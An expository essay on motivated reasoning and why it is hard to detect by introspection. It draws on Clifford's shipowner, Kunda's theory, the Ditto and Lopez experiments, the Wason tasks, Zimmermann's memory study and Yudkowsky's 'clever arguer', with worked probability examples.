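# Motivated Reasoning and Why It Is Hard to Detect from the Inside

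## What motivated reasoning is and why the reasoner might not see it

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Psychologists have found signs of it in how people judge their own characters, their health and their politics, and philosophers wrote about it long before psychology was a field. It is hard to guard against because people who do it usually believe they are following the evidence.

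The standard example comes from *The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the English mathematician William K. Clifford. A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it was not very well built and has often needed repairs. He worries that it may not be seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, that Providence will surely protect families leaving home in search of a better life, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders and contractors of dishonesty. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

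According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the deaths even though his belief was sincere. He also held that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the fault lay in how he came by his belief. Psychologists likewise need to separate how a belief was formed from whether it is true. "Motivated reasoning" describes how someone reaches a belief, and that belief may well be true, so showing that somebody wanted a conclusion does not refute it.

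Francis Bacon wrote in *New Organon* (1620) that "what a man had rather were true he more readily believes", and that the ways in which feelings colour the understanding are "sometimes imperceptible". He then advised students of nature to be suspicious of whatever the mind dwells on with particular satisfaction. This rule works only when the reasoner notices the satisfaction, but by Bacon's own account the influence of feelings can go unnoticed.

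### Kunda's account

Much of the modern research starts from the work of the psychologist Ziva Kunda. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), she distinguished two kinds of motive. An accuracy goal is the wish to reach the true conclusion, whatever it is, while a directional goal is the wish to reach a particular conclusion. She argued that both affect reasoning by influencing which beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. Someone with an accuracy goal uses those that seem most appropriate, while someone with a directional goal uses those most likely to give the answer they want.

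A person can want to be accurate and want a particular conclusion at the same time. In a 1976 experiment that Kunda describes, Berscheid and colleagues had people watch a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to the prospective date and remembered more about that person. They also liked that person better than the other two, which the extra attention did not explain. Kunda interprets this as wanting to know what the date was like and also wanting the date to be nice. Neuberg and Fiske also found closer attention together with warmer judgment in 1987, when a reward was at stake instead of a date. Effort and care are therefore poor evidence that a person's wishes aren't affecting their judgment.

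People cannot believe whatever they like. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong recruited extraverts and introverts, and led some of each group to think that extraversion was an advantage in life and the rest to think that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts shifted their descriptions of themselves towards the trait they had been led to think was an advantage. But the extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, whatever they had heard, because what people already knew about themselves kept the shift small.

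Kunda explained the limit on motivated reasoning by supposing that people who want a conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't construct one, they give up the conclusion. The shipowner could use the ship's record of safe voyages to justify believing it was seaworthy. If it had been taking on water at the quay, his trust in Providence would probably not have been enough to sustain that belief.

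This limit makes motivated reasoning harder to notice. Because the owner cannot believe something just by wishing it were true, he has to find reasons, and some of them are good. The ship did survive those storms. When he looks back over his thinking, he sees that he considered facts and drew a conclusion, and a fair-minded owner would see the same. Pyszczynski and Greenberg called this the "illusion of objectivity" in 1987. Kunda later explained that people do not realise they have used only part of what they know, that they would have recalled different facts if they had wished for a different conclusion, or that they might have been able to argue the opposite case just as well. The owner knows about all those repairs, but he leaves them out of the reasoning that reassures him.

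*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still uses Kunda's definition and still treats the need for a plausible justification as a basic limit. The claim that wishes influence conclusions has held up better than Kunda's account of how they do so. She thought that wishes work largely through a biased search of memory, but conceded that the evidence was mostly indirect and the case "by no means ironclad". Hutmacher and colleagues report a meta-analysis in which people did remember congenial information better, but the effect was small and varied a great deal between studies. More recent work suggests that selective memory often matters little. The clearest effects appear when people evaluate evidence that is already in front of them.

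### Lies, hopes, hunches and bets

Lying and deliberate advocacy can both look like motivated reasoning from the outside. Lying is easier to distinguish. A shipowner who has read a damning survey and tells the emigrants that all is well deceives them but not himself, and he would not let his own children sail. Advocacy is more similar to motivated reasoning. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses attorneys as his example of people who deliberately build a one-sided case, and contrasts them with people who build one without being aware of it. He admits that the line is hard to draw in practice. Clifford's shipowner is difficult to classify because he sincerely believes his ship is safe, yet has "knowingly and willingly" worked himself into that belief. Theories of self-deception try to explain how both could be true of one person.

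Simple wishful thinking dispenses with the case altogether. Someone planning a picnic feels sure that it will stay dry and, when a friend asks why, has nothing to offer. On Kunda's account a motivated reasoner cannot get away with that. (Usage varies here. Hutmacher and colleagues note that "wishful thinking" sometimes serves as a name for the biased evaluation of evidence as well.)

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and read evidence as supporting a hypothesis already in mind, doesn't require wanting the hypothesis to be true. The classic example is a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter tells participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule, and they try to discover it by proposing other triplets. Many guess "successive even numbers", try something like 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and grow more confident. If the rule is "any numbers increasing in size", every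 test of that kind gets a yes and the wrong guess survives. Participants make this mistake even though they have no reason to want the rule to involve even numbers. As Nickerson recounts, Wetherick objected in 1962 that a triplet alone does not reveal what the participant meant to test, since a person might propose 3, 5, 7 to rule out "even numbers". That objection concerns how to interpret the habit of trying only cases that fit one's guess, a habit that several other laboratories also observed.

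Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning may be closely related. Kunda raised the possibility that a wish only affects which question a person asks. A shipowner who hopes his ship is sound asks himself "Is she sound?" rather than "Is she rotten?", and then looks for confirming instances, as people ordinarily do. There is some support for this. People asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves than people asked whether they were introverted, and rated themselves as more extraverted. A wish might also do more, for instance by keeping a person asking hopeful questions until they find some support. Kunda could not tell which was right. If a wish only affects the initial question, the bias is harder to catch from the inside, because the reasoning that follows contains nothing unusual to notice.

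Rationalising a choice already made runs in the other direction, from act to belief. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes it as performing an action and then inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. Bettors at a racetrack, for example, grow more confident in a horse once they have put money on it. Sharot and colleagues tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between holidays in places such as Greece and Thailand. People came to prefer the place they thought they had chosen, although they had made no choice. Cushman argues that the habit is useful on average, because instincts and customs carry information that a person can recover by asking what would have made the action reasonable. The shipowner's case is different because his ship is still in port and he is reasoning towards a decision. But "rationalisation" can also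 mean finding reasons for a conclusion that something else has fixed. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) uses the word in a similar sense, for cases where a factor such as self-interest makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases the search for justifications. The shipowner is rationalising in this wider sense, even though he has not yet acted.

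### Priors and likelihood ratios

Some arithmetic helps to show where a wish can get in. A prior is the probability that a person gives a hypothesis before the new evidence. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

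Suppose the owner starts out thinking his ship is equally likely to be sound or unsound, so his prior odds are 1 to 1. His evidence is that the ship came home safely from its last voyage. Say that a sound ship comes home 99 times in 100 and an unsound one 90 times in 100. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.90, or 1.1, so the new odds are 1.1 to 1, and his confidence that the ship is sound should rise from 50% to about 52%. Ten such voyages would raise it to about 72% if the ship were not also getting older.

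Now suppose he wants the ship to be sound. He asks how often a sound ship comes home, likes the answer, and gives little thought to how often an unsound one does. Nickerson cites several studies in which people did roughly this, considering how well the evidence fit their hypothesis and neglecting how well it would fit the alternative. Or he does think about unsound ships, but he remembers a few notorious wrecks and supposes that such ships come home only 30 times in 100. The ratio is then 3.3, and a single safe voyage raises his confidence that the ship is sound to 77%. He won't find the mistake by checking his arithmetic, because the mistake is in his estimate for unsound ships, and he had a reason for that estimate.

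### Three premises and a conclusion

The case for thinking that motivated reasoning is hard to detect from the inside goes like this:

1. A wish acts by selecting among reasoning steps that each look ordinary.
2. Introspection, attending directly to one's own mind, shows the steps and not what selected them.
3. People check themselves for bias mainly by introspection.

So the check comes back clean whether or not they are biased.

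The conclusion more or less follows from the three premises, and the later sections test each of them. Kunda's theory is the main support for premise 1. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006), a review, supports premise 3. It found that people give heavy weight to their thoughts and motives when judging their own bias, but look more at behaviour when judging other people's. Pronin treats this as one source of the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others. She adds that people generally assume they would be aware of any bias they had.

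As in the last example, the strength of a clean self-check as evidence can be measured by its likelihood ratio. If unbiased people pass their own inspection 99 times in 100 and biased people pass 90 times in 100, the ratio is 1.1, and passing is as much evidence as one safe voyage. If the argument holds in full strength, both groups pass equally often, so the ratio is 1 and passing is no evidence at all.

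Clifford would have rejected this. In a second story, agitators publish false accusations against their neighbours and sincerely believe them. He says that any of them who chose to examine himself would know he had no right to his belief. On that view, anyone who looks honestly can find the evidence.

He may be partly right, and premise 2 looks like the weakest part of the argument. The shipowner could feel that his doubts made him unhappy, and a person might also notice himself dismissing a suspicion. Kunda herself proposed that discomfort can signal that a person is worried about a conclusion, which sets off the search for a way around it. If so, people can sometimes detect a sign of their own motivated reasoning through introspection, though they may misread it. In the 1970s experiments she drew on, people who had agreed to argue against their own opinions readily blamed their unease on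 a pill or an unpleasant room, though Kunda suspected that such easy mistakes might be peculiar to that kind of experiment.

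## How welcome conclusions get less scrutiny

Unease can prompt a person to look again at a conclusion, but a welcome conclusion causes none. When the shipowner remembers the storms his ship has survived, he feels relieved, and relief gives him no reason to keep thinking. He may stop there without having pushed any doubt aside, because none has come up yet.

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this in 1991 as a difference between two questions. People in effect ask "Can I believe this?" about a conclusion they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike. The answer to the first question is nearly always yes because almost any claim has some evidence for it, while the answer to the second is often no because almost any evidence has some weakness.

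Dawson, Gilovich and Regan point out in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002) that either standard looks reasonable on its own. American courts use a strict one in criminal trials and a looser one in civil trials, which is how one jury could acquit O. J. Simpson of murder and another hold him liable for the same deaths. The problem arises when people choose the standard according to the conclusion they want. The shipowner could notice he was doing this only by comparing this judgment with one where he hoped for the opposite answer.

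### The strip that never changed colour

The best-known evidence comes from three experiments that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. In the first, participants judged the intelligence of students, expecting to work with the one they rated higher. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the experiment. Participants turned over cards with damning information about a student, one at a time, and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going, apparently hoping for something better.

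The other two experiments used a fake medical test. Participants put saliva on a paper strip that supposedly detected a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The experimenters told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result, which was good news for one group and bad news for the other. Those who got bad news waited longer before accepting that the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have upset the result, and rated the test as less accurate.

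The people who got good news had presumably slept badly or skipped meals about as often as those who got bad news. Those facts were just as relevant to their results, but they had less reason to mention them. Their reasoning would not have seemed careless to them, since most people do not list the ways a reassuring test might have gone wrong. People can also have good reasons to recheck bad news. A diagnosis may call for treatment, so a mistake could have serious consequences, and anyone who expects to be healthy has some reason to doubt a result that conflicts with that expectation. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence of this difference in checking than of its cause.

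Ditto and other colleagues then tested how carefully people process welcome and unwelcome news. In a 1998 study, men read a woman's assessment of them and learned whether she had written it freely or had been told to be positive or negative. Men who got a bad assessment took the instructions into account, but men who got a flattering one mostly did not, and concluded that she liked them either way. When the experimenters gave the men a second mental task at the same time, those with bad assessments also stopped taking the instructions into account. This suggests that the extra scrutiny takes effort, and that the men with good news were not making that effort.

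Gibson (2020), in *Self-deception as omission*, calls this a "quantity-of-processing" account and contrasts it with Kunda's, in which a wish changes the kind of reasoning a person does. Ditto and Lopez thought it awkward that, on Kunda's account, people would seem to need to know, at some level, what answer each rule of inference would give in order to choose the one that gives the answer they want. Gibson replies that the choice need not be intentional. The quantity account avoids this problem because it only requires people to accept good news "at face value" and think harder about bad news.

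Even that explanation may be too elaborate for some cases. *The automatic nature of motivated belief updating* (2018) raises the possibility that people reject unwelcome information automatically, without reasoning about it, and remarks that theories of motivated reasoning had assumed that reasoning takes place. The two proposals may describe different people, or the same person at different times.

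### Why an unexamined answer feels checked

Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten cents comes to mind at once and feels right. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

The psychologist Valerie Thompson proposed in 2009 that quick thinking of this kind produces both an answer and a "feeling of rightness" about it. On her theory, which Ackerman and Thompson (2017) describe, the feeling helps determine whether slower, more effortful thinking follows. People tend to keep the answer and move on when the feeling is strong, and to think again when it is weak.

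An answer feels right partly because it came quickly. In two experiments with logic and probability problems, *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* found that the speed of people's first answers predicted the feeling of rightness, which in turn predicted how long they spent rethinking and whether they changed their minds. Speed also predicted how confident people were when they looked back. Somebody who asks "Am I sure about this?" may therefore be judging partly by how easily the answer came. Confidence that comes from an easy answer could feel much like confidence that comes from a careful check. In a second review, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) note that people use confidence to decide how much effort to make, even though it is not always well matched to accuracy.

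People who say the ball costs ten cents don't want that to be true. Thompson's research concerns easy answers rather than wanted ones, so applying it to the shipowner extends it, though this seems fairly safe, at least in his case. The safe voyages come readily to mind, he doesn't want to dwell on the repairs, and the resulting judgment feels like one he has looked into.

People may get some warning when they accept a bad argument with a believable conclusion. Researchers have studied arguments such as "All famous musicians are creative, everyone who takes drugs is creative, so all famous musicians take drugs." The conclusion does not follow, but many people find it believable and accept it. According to *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* (Bialek and Terbeck, 2016), people who accept such arguments are slower and less confident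 than when logic and belief agree. They seem to sense that something is wrong, but usually can't say what and don't correct it.

The same research includes a challenge to the idea of uneven scrutiny. The traditional explanation was that people examine an argument's logic only when they find its conclusion unbelievable. Dube and colleagues argued in 2010 that people might reason equally well in both cases but be readier to say "valid" when they believe the conclusion, which would bias their verdicts rather than their reasoning. Later experiments complicated this account without clearly settling the dispute. It matters here because Ditto's participants could also have been shifting their verdicts. It would help to use a task on which being readier to say no does not give the right answer.

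### The four-card task

Peter Wason, who devised the 2, 4, 6 puzzle, also devised one with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side always has an even number on the other. The solver has to say which cards must be turned over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is E and 7. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule, and only those two could turn out to be such a card. Turning over the 4 can't disprove the rule, which allows either a vowel or a consonant behind it. In a typical study, about one person in five gets this right. Most of the rest choose the 4 or leave out the 7. Offering money for the correct answer barely helps.

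Dawson and colleagues suspected that disliking a rule would help people test it. They gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, written so that nearly everyone would score clearly high or low. The students then read about a supposed study of monks and rabbis. Half the low scorers, chosen at random, tested the hypothesis that all the monks and rabbis with low scores had died early, and the other half tested the hypothesis that all those with high scores had. The high scorers were also randomly split, 13 to 9, between the two hypotheses. Each student saw four cards representing four of the monks and rabbis: one low scorer, one high scorer, one who had died early and one who had died late. The students chose two cards to turn over.

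Of the 24 students whose own type was supposed to die young, 11 (46%) chose correctly. Of the 20 for whom the bad news concerned other people, 2 (10%) did. Nearly everyone picked the card for the type named in the rule. The groups differed in how often they also picked the "late death" card, which might reveal a person of that type who had lived long.

A sample of 44 people is enough to show that there is probably an effect, but too small to show how big it is. The gap is 36 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 12 to 60. If two more of the unthreatened students had found the right cards, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

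A second experiment, with 80 students, used the standard instructions, which allow any number of cards. The students supplied stereotypes about groups they belonged to, and the experimenters turned these into rules such as "All women are bad drivers" or "All Asian Americans are smart". Of the 31 students given a negative stereotype of their own group, 16 (52%) succeeded. The success rate was 16% for negative stereotypes of other groups, 14% for positive stereotypes of one's own group and 20% for positive stereotypes of other groups. The gap is almost the same size as in the first experiment, which gives the finding some support, though the same laboratory ran both studies and some of the comparison groups were very small.

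In the second experiment, a woman who drives well is herself a counterexample to "All women are bad drivers", so she may think of looking for good drivers whether or not she wants the claim to be false. The first experiment does not have this problem, because the students did not yet know when they would die. It is the cleaner study but also the smaller one, and it would be worth repeating independently with a few hundred people.

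If the result is real, a change of verdict can't explain it, because the students were choosing which cards to inspect, and being inclined to reject a rule isn't enough to know which card could refute it. Gibson describes a related 1987 finding by Ginossar and Trope. People judging whether a cab in an accident was green usually neglect how common green cabs are. When asked to answer as the green company's lawyer, they used that information much more reliably.

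The students in the unthreatened groups presumably had the same ability as the others, since rules were assigned at random in the first experiment, but they had no reason to use it. Dawson and colleagues doubt that the successful students had grasped the general strategy. They were probably thinking something like "this can't be right" and looking for a way to reject the rule, which happened to be the correct way to test it.

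### Stopping at the first good report

The harm from a lower standard for good news is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the shipowner consults one surveyor after another, and each independently gives the right answer two times in three. The owner accepts that the ship is sound as soon as favourable reports lead by one, but accepts that it is unsound only when unfavourable reports lead by three.

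Suppose the ship is in fact unsound, so that each report has a 1/3 chance of being favourable. Let a(k) be the chance that he ends up believing it sound when favourable reports currently lead by k. Then a(1) = 1, a(−3) = 0, and in between:

a(k) = ⅓ a(k+1) + ⅔ a(k−1)

So each step up in the lead adds twice as much to the chance as the step before. The four steps from −3 to 1 add amounts in the proportions 1, 2, 4 and 8, which total 15. He starts at zero, three steps up, so his chance of wrongly accepting the ship is (1 + 2 + 4)/15, or 7 in 15. If he demanded a lead of three for either answer, the six steps would total 63, and the chance would be 7/63, or 1 in 9.

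So the lower standard raises his rate of false reassurance from 11% to 47%. But he may still have judged the evidence correctly. If fifteen such owners have sound ships and fifteen have unsound ones, then by the same calculation 14 of the first group and 7 of the second will accept their ships as sound. Two-thirds of those 21 owners are right. A lead of one report has a likelihood ratio of 2, so an owner who began at even odds should now think the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of two-thirds. If he stops there and records "2 to 1", he is perfectly calibrated.

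The owner's error is to record the ship as "sound". He then treats the matter as settled, puts the emigrants aboard, and forgets that he would have demanded far more evidence before believing it unsound. Of the nine owners who conclude that their ships are unsound, eight are right (odds of 8 to 1). Owners who reach either conclusion might say "I looked into it", but those who conclude "unsound" have looked much further.

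People do seem to stop early in this way. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* reports an experiment in which participants saw a series of events and had to work out which of two hidden states they were in, one of which paid better. They needed less evidence to decide that they were in the better-paying state. A person might stop early because the answer they want has a head start, or because they give each favourable event too much weight. Both produce similar behaviour, so the researchers fitted a mathematical model to separate them, and the best-fitting version included both. This is worse than the shipowner's case, because he has only the head start. Someone who also gives favourable reports too much weight would be wrong to write down even "2 to 1".

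### A check never made and a defence built

Someone who stops looking after the first favourable report can keep a belief without having to defend it. Kunda's motivated reasoner does more work, constructing a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Prims (2024), in *Call it a conspiracy*, tried to distinguish these two processes by asking why people fail to recognise conspiracy theories they believe. They might work out reasons why their own beliefs don't qualify, or the question might never occur to them. Prims reasoned that inventing excuses takes time, so mistakes should be slow if people are doing this and quick if they never consider the question.

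In the first study, 254 people recruited online read twenty summaries of news articles, ten of which contained conspiracy theories. They rated how true each one was and then decided whether it contained a conspiracy theory, while the survey software timed them. The more they believed a conspiracy article, the less likely they were to recognise it as one, especially when they answered quickly. Each standard deviation of extra belief cut the odds of recognition by 63% among quick answers and 40% among slow ones. This difference is tentative, because the key statistical result weakened to p = .084 when Prims left out the extremely slow responses.

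The second study, with 251 people, used short statements written for the purpose and gave half the participants a definition: powerful people secretly working together at others' expense. Among participants without the definition, answering quickly again made believers worse at recognising their own conspiracy theories. This effect disappeared among those given the definition, even when slow responses were excluded. The definition also made people more likely to call ordinary statements conspiracy theories.

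Prims concludes that people are blind to their conspiracy beliefs and not motivated to deny them, but the evidence for blindness is stronger than the evidence against motivation. Quick mistakes are evidence against a defence that people build on the spot, but Ditto's account, in which a wish makes people skip the check, also predicts them. A believer might also have settled on an excuse years ago and need no time to recall it. And Prims measured how long people took without controlling it, so slow and quick responders may have differed in other ways.

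The difference between skipping a check and building a defence still matters for anyone trying to catch the bias in themselves. Someone who skipped the check has no suspicious reasoning to find, but a specific question can prompt the check. If they have already built a defence, they will have an answer to that question. In Prims's study, even the people who made the check gave up little of their belief. Many agreed that a statement was a conspiracy theory and then rated it completely true, and those who received the definition believed the theories about as much as those who did not.

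### Kelly's defence of uneven scrutiny

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that uneven scrutiny can be reasonable at each step. He was discussing an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and each side reported becoming more convinced. People in that position spend longer on the study that goes against them, look for other ways to explain its results, and often find one. A finding supports a hypothesis less strongly once there is a plausible alternative explanation for it, so they are right to discount the study. They have no alternative explanation for the study they liked, because they did not look for one, so they are right to keep giving it weight. Their final belief fits the evidence and the explanations they have.

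Kelly also thinks it is not obviously wrong to spend more effort on the unwelcome study. Nobody has time to examine everything equally, so scientists puzzle over the results their theories can't explain and leave the rest alone.

A calculation shows where this works and where it fails. Suppose that half of all surveyors are competent and right three times in four, while the rest are right only half the time. The shipowner has eight reports, four favourable and four unfavourable. He looks into the four surveyors who condemned his ship, finds that two are incompetent, and correctly discards their reports. He now has four favourable reports and two unfavourable ones. If he treats all six surveyors as competent, he gives each report a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, he arrives at 3⁴/3², or 9 to 1 that the ship is sound.

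But he hasn't checked the four favourable surveyors, and he knows that half of all surveyors are useless. An unchecked surveyor has a 5/8 chance of giving a favourable report if the ship is sound and a 3/8 chance if it is not, so each favourable report has a likelihood ratio of only 5/3. Together, the four reports favour the ship being sound by a factor of about 7.7, while the reports from the two competent surveyors who condemned it favour the opposite by a factor of 9. His confidence that the ship is sound should therefore be about 46%, not 90%.

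The owner was right to reject every report he rejected, but he was wrong to treat the unchecked reports as though they had passed the check. Kelly's argument therefore applies to an owner who doesn't know that he checked only one side, or doesn't know how often surveyors are incompetent, but not to this owner, who knows both. He can correct the mistake without knowing anything about his own motives, because he only has to remember whose credentials he looked up.

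The comparison with science also has a limit. A scientist who examines surprising results more closely should do so whichever theory they count against, including a rival's, whereas the shipowner gives extra scrutiny to whichever answer would cost him money. People often expect what they hope for, so the two policies are hard to tell apart in practice, but they differ when good news is surprising. An owner who had expected his old ship to fail its survey, and then heard that it had passed, would by Kelly's reasoning have grounds to question the surveyor.

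## How the search for evidence favours the wanted answer

In the last example, the shipowner had eight reports and checked only half of the surveyors who wrote them. He could also go wrong earlier, when he decides which surveyors to ask. If he avoids the strict ones, he can read every report fairly and still conclude that a rotten ship is sound. People can search selectively in this way when they choose what to read, try to remember something, or decide which considerations matter.

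### Choosing what to read

To study how people choose what to read, psychologists usually ask participants for an opinion or a decision, such as whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty, and then offer them a list of articles on the same subject. Participants see only titles or summaries, and typically half the articles support their view. In an early version from 1961, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more to a child's development and then chose between speeches on the two positions. Most chose the speech that supported their own view.

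Hart, Albarracín and colleagues combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009). On average, people preferred material that agreed with their existing views by 0.36 standard deviations, or odds of nearly two to one. Dolores Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out opposing views about one time in three.

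The preference for agreeable material was 0.51 on issues tied to people's values, such as abortion, and 0.24 on other issues. When opposing material was more useful for the task at hand, such as preparing for a debate, people preferred it by 0.39. Only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis were in that position, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Still, people evidently can look for unwelcome evidence when they have a use for it. Albarracín's example was a buyer who loves a house and has it inspected anyway. But the preference for agreeable material was no weaker on matters that could affect participants' own lives, such as smoking or the choice of a career.

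People may skip opposing articles without wanting a particular answer. Someone who believes a claim has some reason to expect that articles against it are wrong, and may skip them to save time. If that were the whole explanation, the most confident people should avoid opposing articles most. Hart and colleagues found the opposite. The preference for agreeing articles was 0.23 among confident people and 0.45 among unconfident ones, which looks more like people protecting a belief they feel unsure about. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted many things as confidence, including being in a good mood.

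Researchers once disputed whether people prefer agreeable messages. A 1965 review by Freedman and Sears found that laboratory experiments contradicted this preference as often as they supported it. Hart and colleagues saw no sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, but they relied on inspecting plots, which is a weak test. In addition, 84% of their groups were university students. Wimmer and colleagues (2026) still describe the more recent research as converging on the preference. The average preference seems real, but choices among titles in a laboratory are a poor guide to its strength in ordinary life.

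People may also choose how bad news reaches them. In *Protecting the Ego* (Castagnetti and Schmacker, 2020), participants picked the format in which they would learn how their IQ ranked against other people's. They favoured formats that made bad news less prominent, and they changed their beliefs less when bad news came in that form. When the feedback was about a random number, making bad news less prominent had no such effect.

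### Remembering good news

People can forget bad news that they couldn't avoid. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong also tested memory in 1990, again after leading students to think that either extraversion or introversion was an advantage. When the students then recalled their own past behaviour, they tended to start with an example of the favoured trait, and they recalled such examples faster. They didn't need to invent anything, since most people have been talkative at one party and eager to leave another. One weakness of the study is that thinking about why extraversion is useful could bring extraverted memories to mind even in someone who doesn't care about being extraverted.

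The economist Florian Zimmermann ran a stronger test in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020). He gave students in Bonn an IQ test and put them in groups of ten. He then told each student whether they had ranked above or below each of three other members of their group, chosen at random. Two students with the same rank could get different news because of this random choice. Without it, the students who got bad news might simply have been those with worse memories.

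In Zimmermann's 2019 working paper, students estimated their chance of being in the top half of their group, then learned whether they had beaten each of three other members. Some gave a second estimate right away. Those who had beaten at least two of the three raised their estimates by an average of 11 percentage points, and the rest lowered theirs by 14. Other students gave their second estimate a month later. Good news still raised it by 11 points, but bad news lowered it by only 4.

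A further 118 students came back after a month and tried to recall the news itself, for a reward of two euros. Of those who had been given good news, 91% recalled it correctly, compared with 50% of those given bad news (the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 26 to 55 points). All but one of the students in this part of the study had remembered it correctly about 20 minutes after hearing it.

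Hopeful guessing could explain some of this gap, because a student who has forgotten the result and guesses "I beat two of them" will be right more often if the news was good. But a quarter of the students with bad news said they could not recall it, compared with 4% of those with good news, and that answer paid nothing. When Zimmermann gave 45 students a hard memory task about meaningless numbers, only one chose that answer. The students with bad news also remembered less about the IQ test in general, but remembered unrelated parts of the session about as well as everyone else. This looks more like avoiding the subject than guessing.

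Students often still remembered the bad news. When Zimmermann offered 50 euros for a correct answer, 77% of students with bad news got it right, compared with 85% of those with good news, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Accuracy also improved when he told students at the first session that they would need an accurate estimate of their rank in a month. Bad news then lowered their estimates by about 16 points after a month, compared with 4 without that notice. He ran these two versions in 2017 and the original ones in 2016, so he did not randomly assign students to the higher or lower incentives. The effect of incentives is therefore less certain than the effect of good and bad news.

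The gap in recall is much larger than the small average effect in the meta-analysis by Hutmacher and colleagues. People may have an unusually strong reason to forget private bad news about their own intelligence. The size of the gap may also be specific to one laboratory's study, so it would be unwise to expect people to forget half of all bad news within a month.

Zimmermann's students seem to have interpreted the bad news fairly when they heard it, since he found only weak signs that they gave good news more weight at that stage. A student who reviewed her reasoning a month later might find that her estimate fitted everything she remembered, and there would be no faulty inference for her to find.

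### Choosing what counts

A person who has all the evidence can still favour one answer by deciding which parts matter most. In 2004 Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley asked men to choose a manager for a construction company. One of the two strongest candidates was better educated and the other had more experience. About three-quarters of the men chose the better-educated candidate when they did not know the candidates' sexes, and a similar share did so when that candidate was a man. When the better-educated candidate was a woman, fewer than half chose her, and the men were less likely to rank education as the most important qualification.

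Ranking either experience or education first is easy to defend, so a man who puts experience first can give good reasons and has no way of seeing that he would have put education first if the names had been swapped. The experimenters could see it only by comparing groups. The habit is not limited to one prejudice. In their studies of college admissions, participants tended to prefer a Black applicant and to give more weight to grades or to advanced classes depending on which favoured that applicant.

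It is less clear that these people deceived themselves. Someone who knows he wants to hire the man, and needs a respectable reason, would also say that experience matters most. His rankings would look the same if he had sincerely come to believe it. In either case, an employer could remove much of the opportunity to favour a preferred candidate by setting the criteria before seeing the candidates.

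### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, described an extreme case in a 2007 essay, *The Bottom Line*. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Various signs indicate which one, but none is known to be perfectly reliable. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B pays more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with all the signs that favour box B and leaves out those that favour box A.

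Yudkowsky argues that arguments written after the conclusion can't make it more reliable. The arguer wrote "box B" because its owner paid more, and he would have written it wherever the diamond was. If the owner who pays more has the diamond half the time, the arguer's conclusion is right half the time, however good his arguments look. Yudkowsky contrasts him with a curious inquirer who first lists all the signs and then works out that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. Different signs would have led her to a different probability. In a sequel, *Rationalization*, Yudkowsky calls her method a forward flow from evidence to conclusion and the arguer's a backward flow from conclusion to evidence.

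This claim is only about the arguer's conclusion. His audience may still learn something from him, because the signs he lists are real. A buyer who also hears from an arguer for box A may learn a good deal from the two together. Similarly, a valid proof is still valid if the mathematician was hoping to prove that theorem.

*The Bottom Line* seems to ask for something that people can't do. *Against the Bottom Line*, a post by the pseudonymous gRR on the rationality forum LessWrong, objects that a conclusion nearly always comes first. It arrives by intuition, through a process that people usually can't observe in themselves. The thinker then looks for a chain of reasoning to support it, checks that reasoning, and repairs or discards whatever is defective. gRR says that an argument has no direction unless the thinker has a conclusion in mind.

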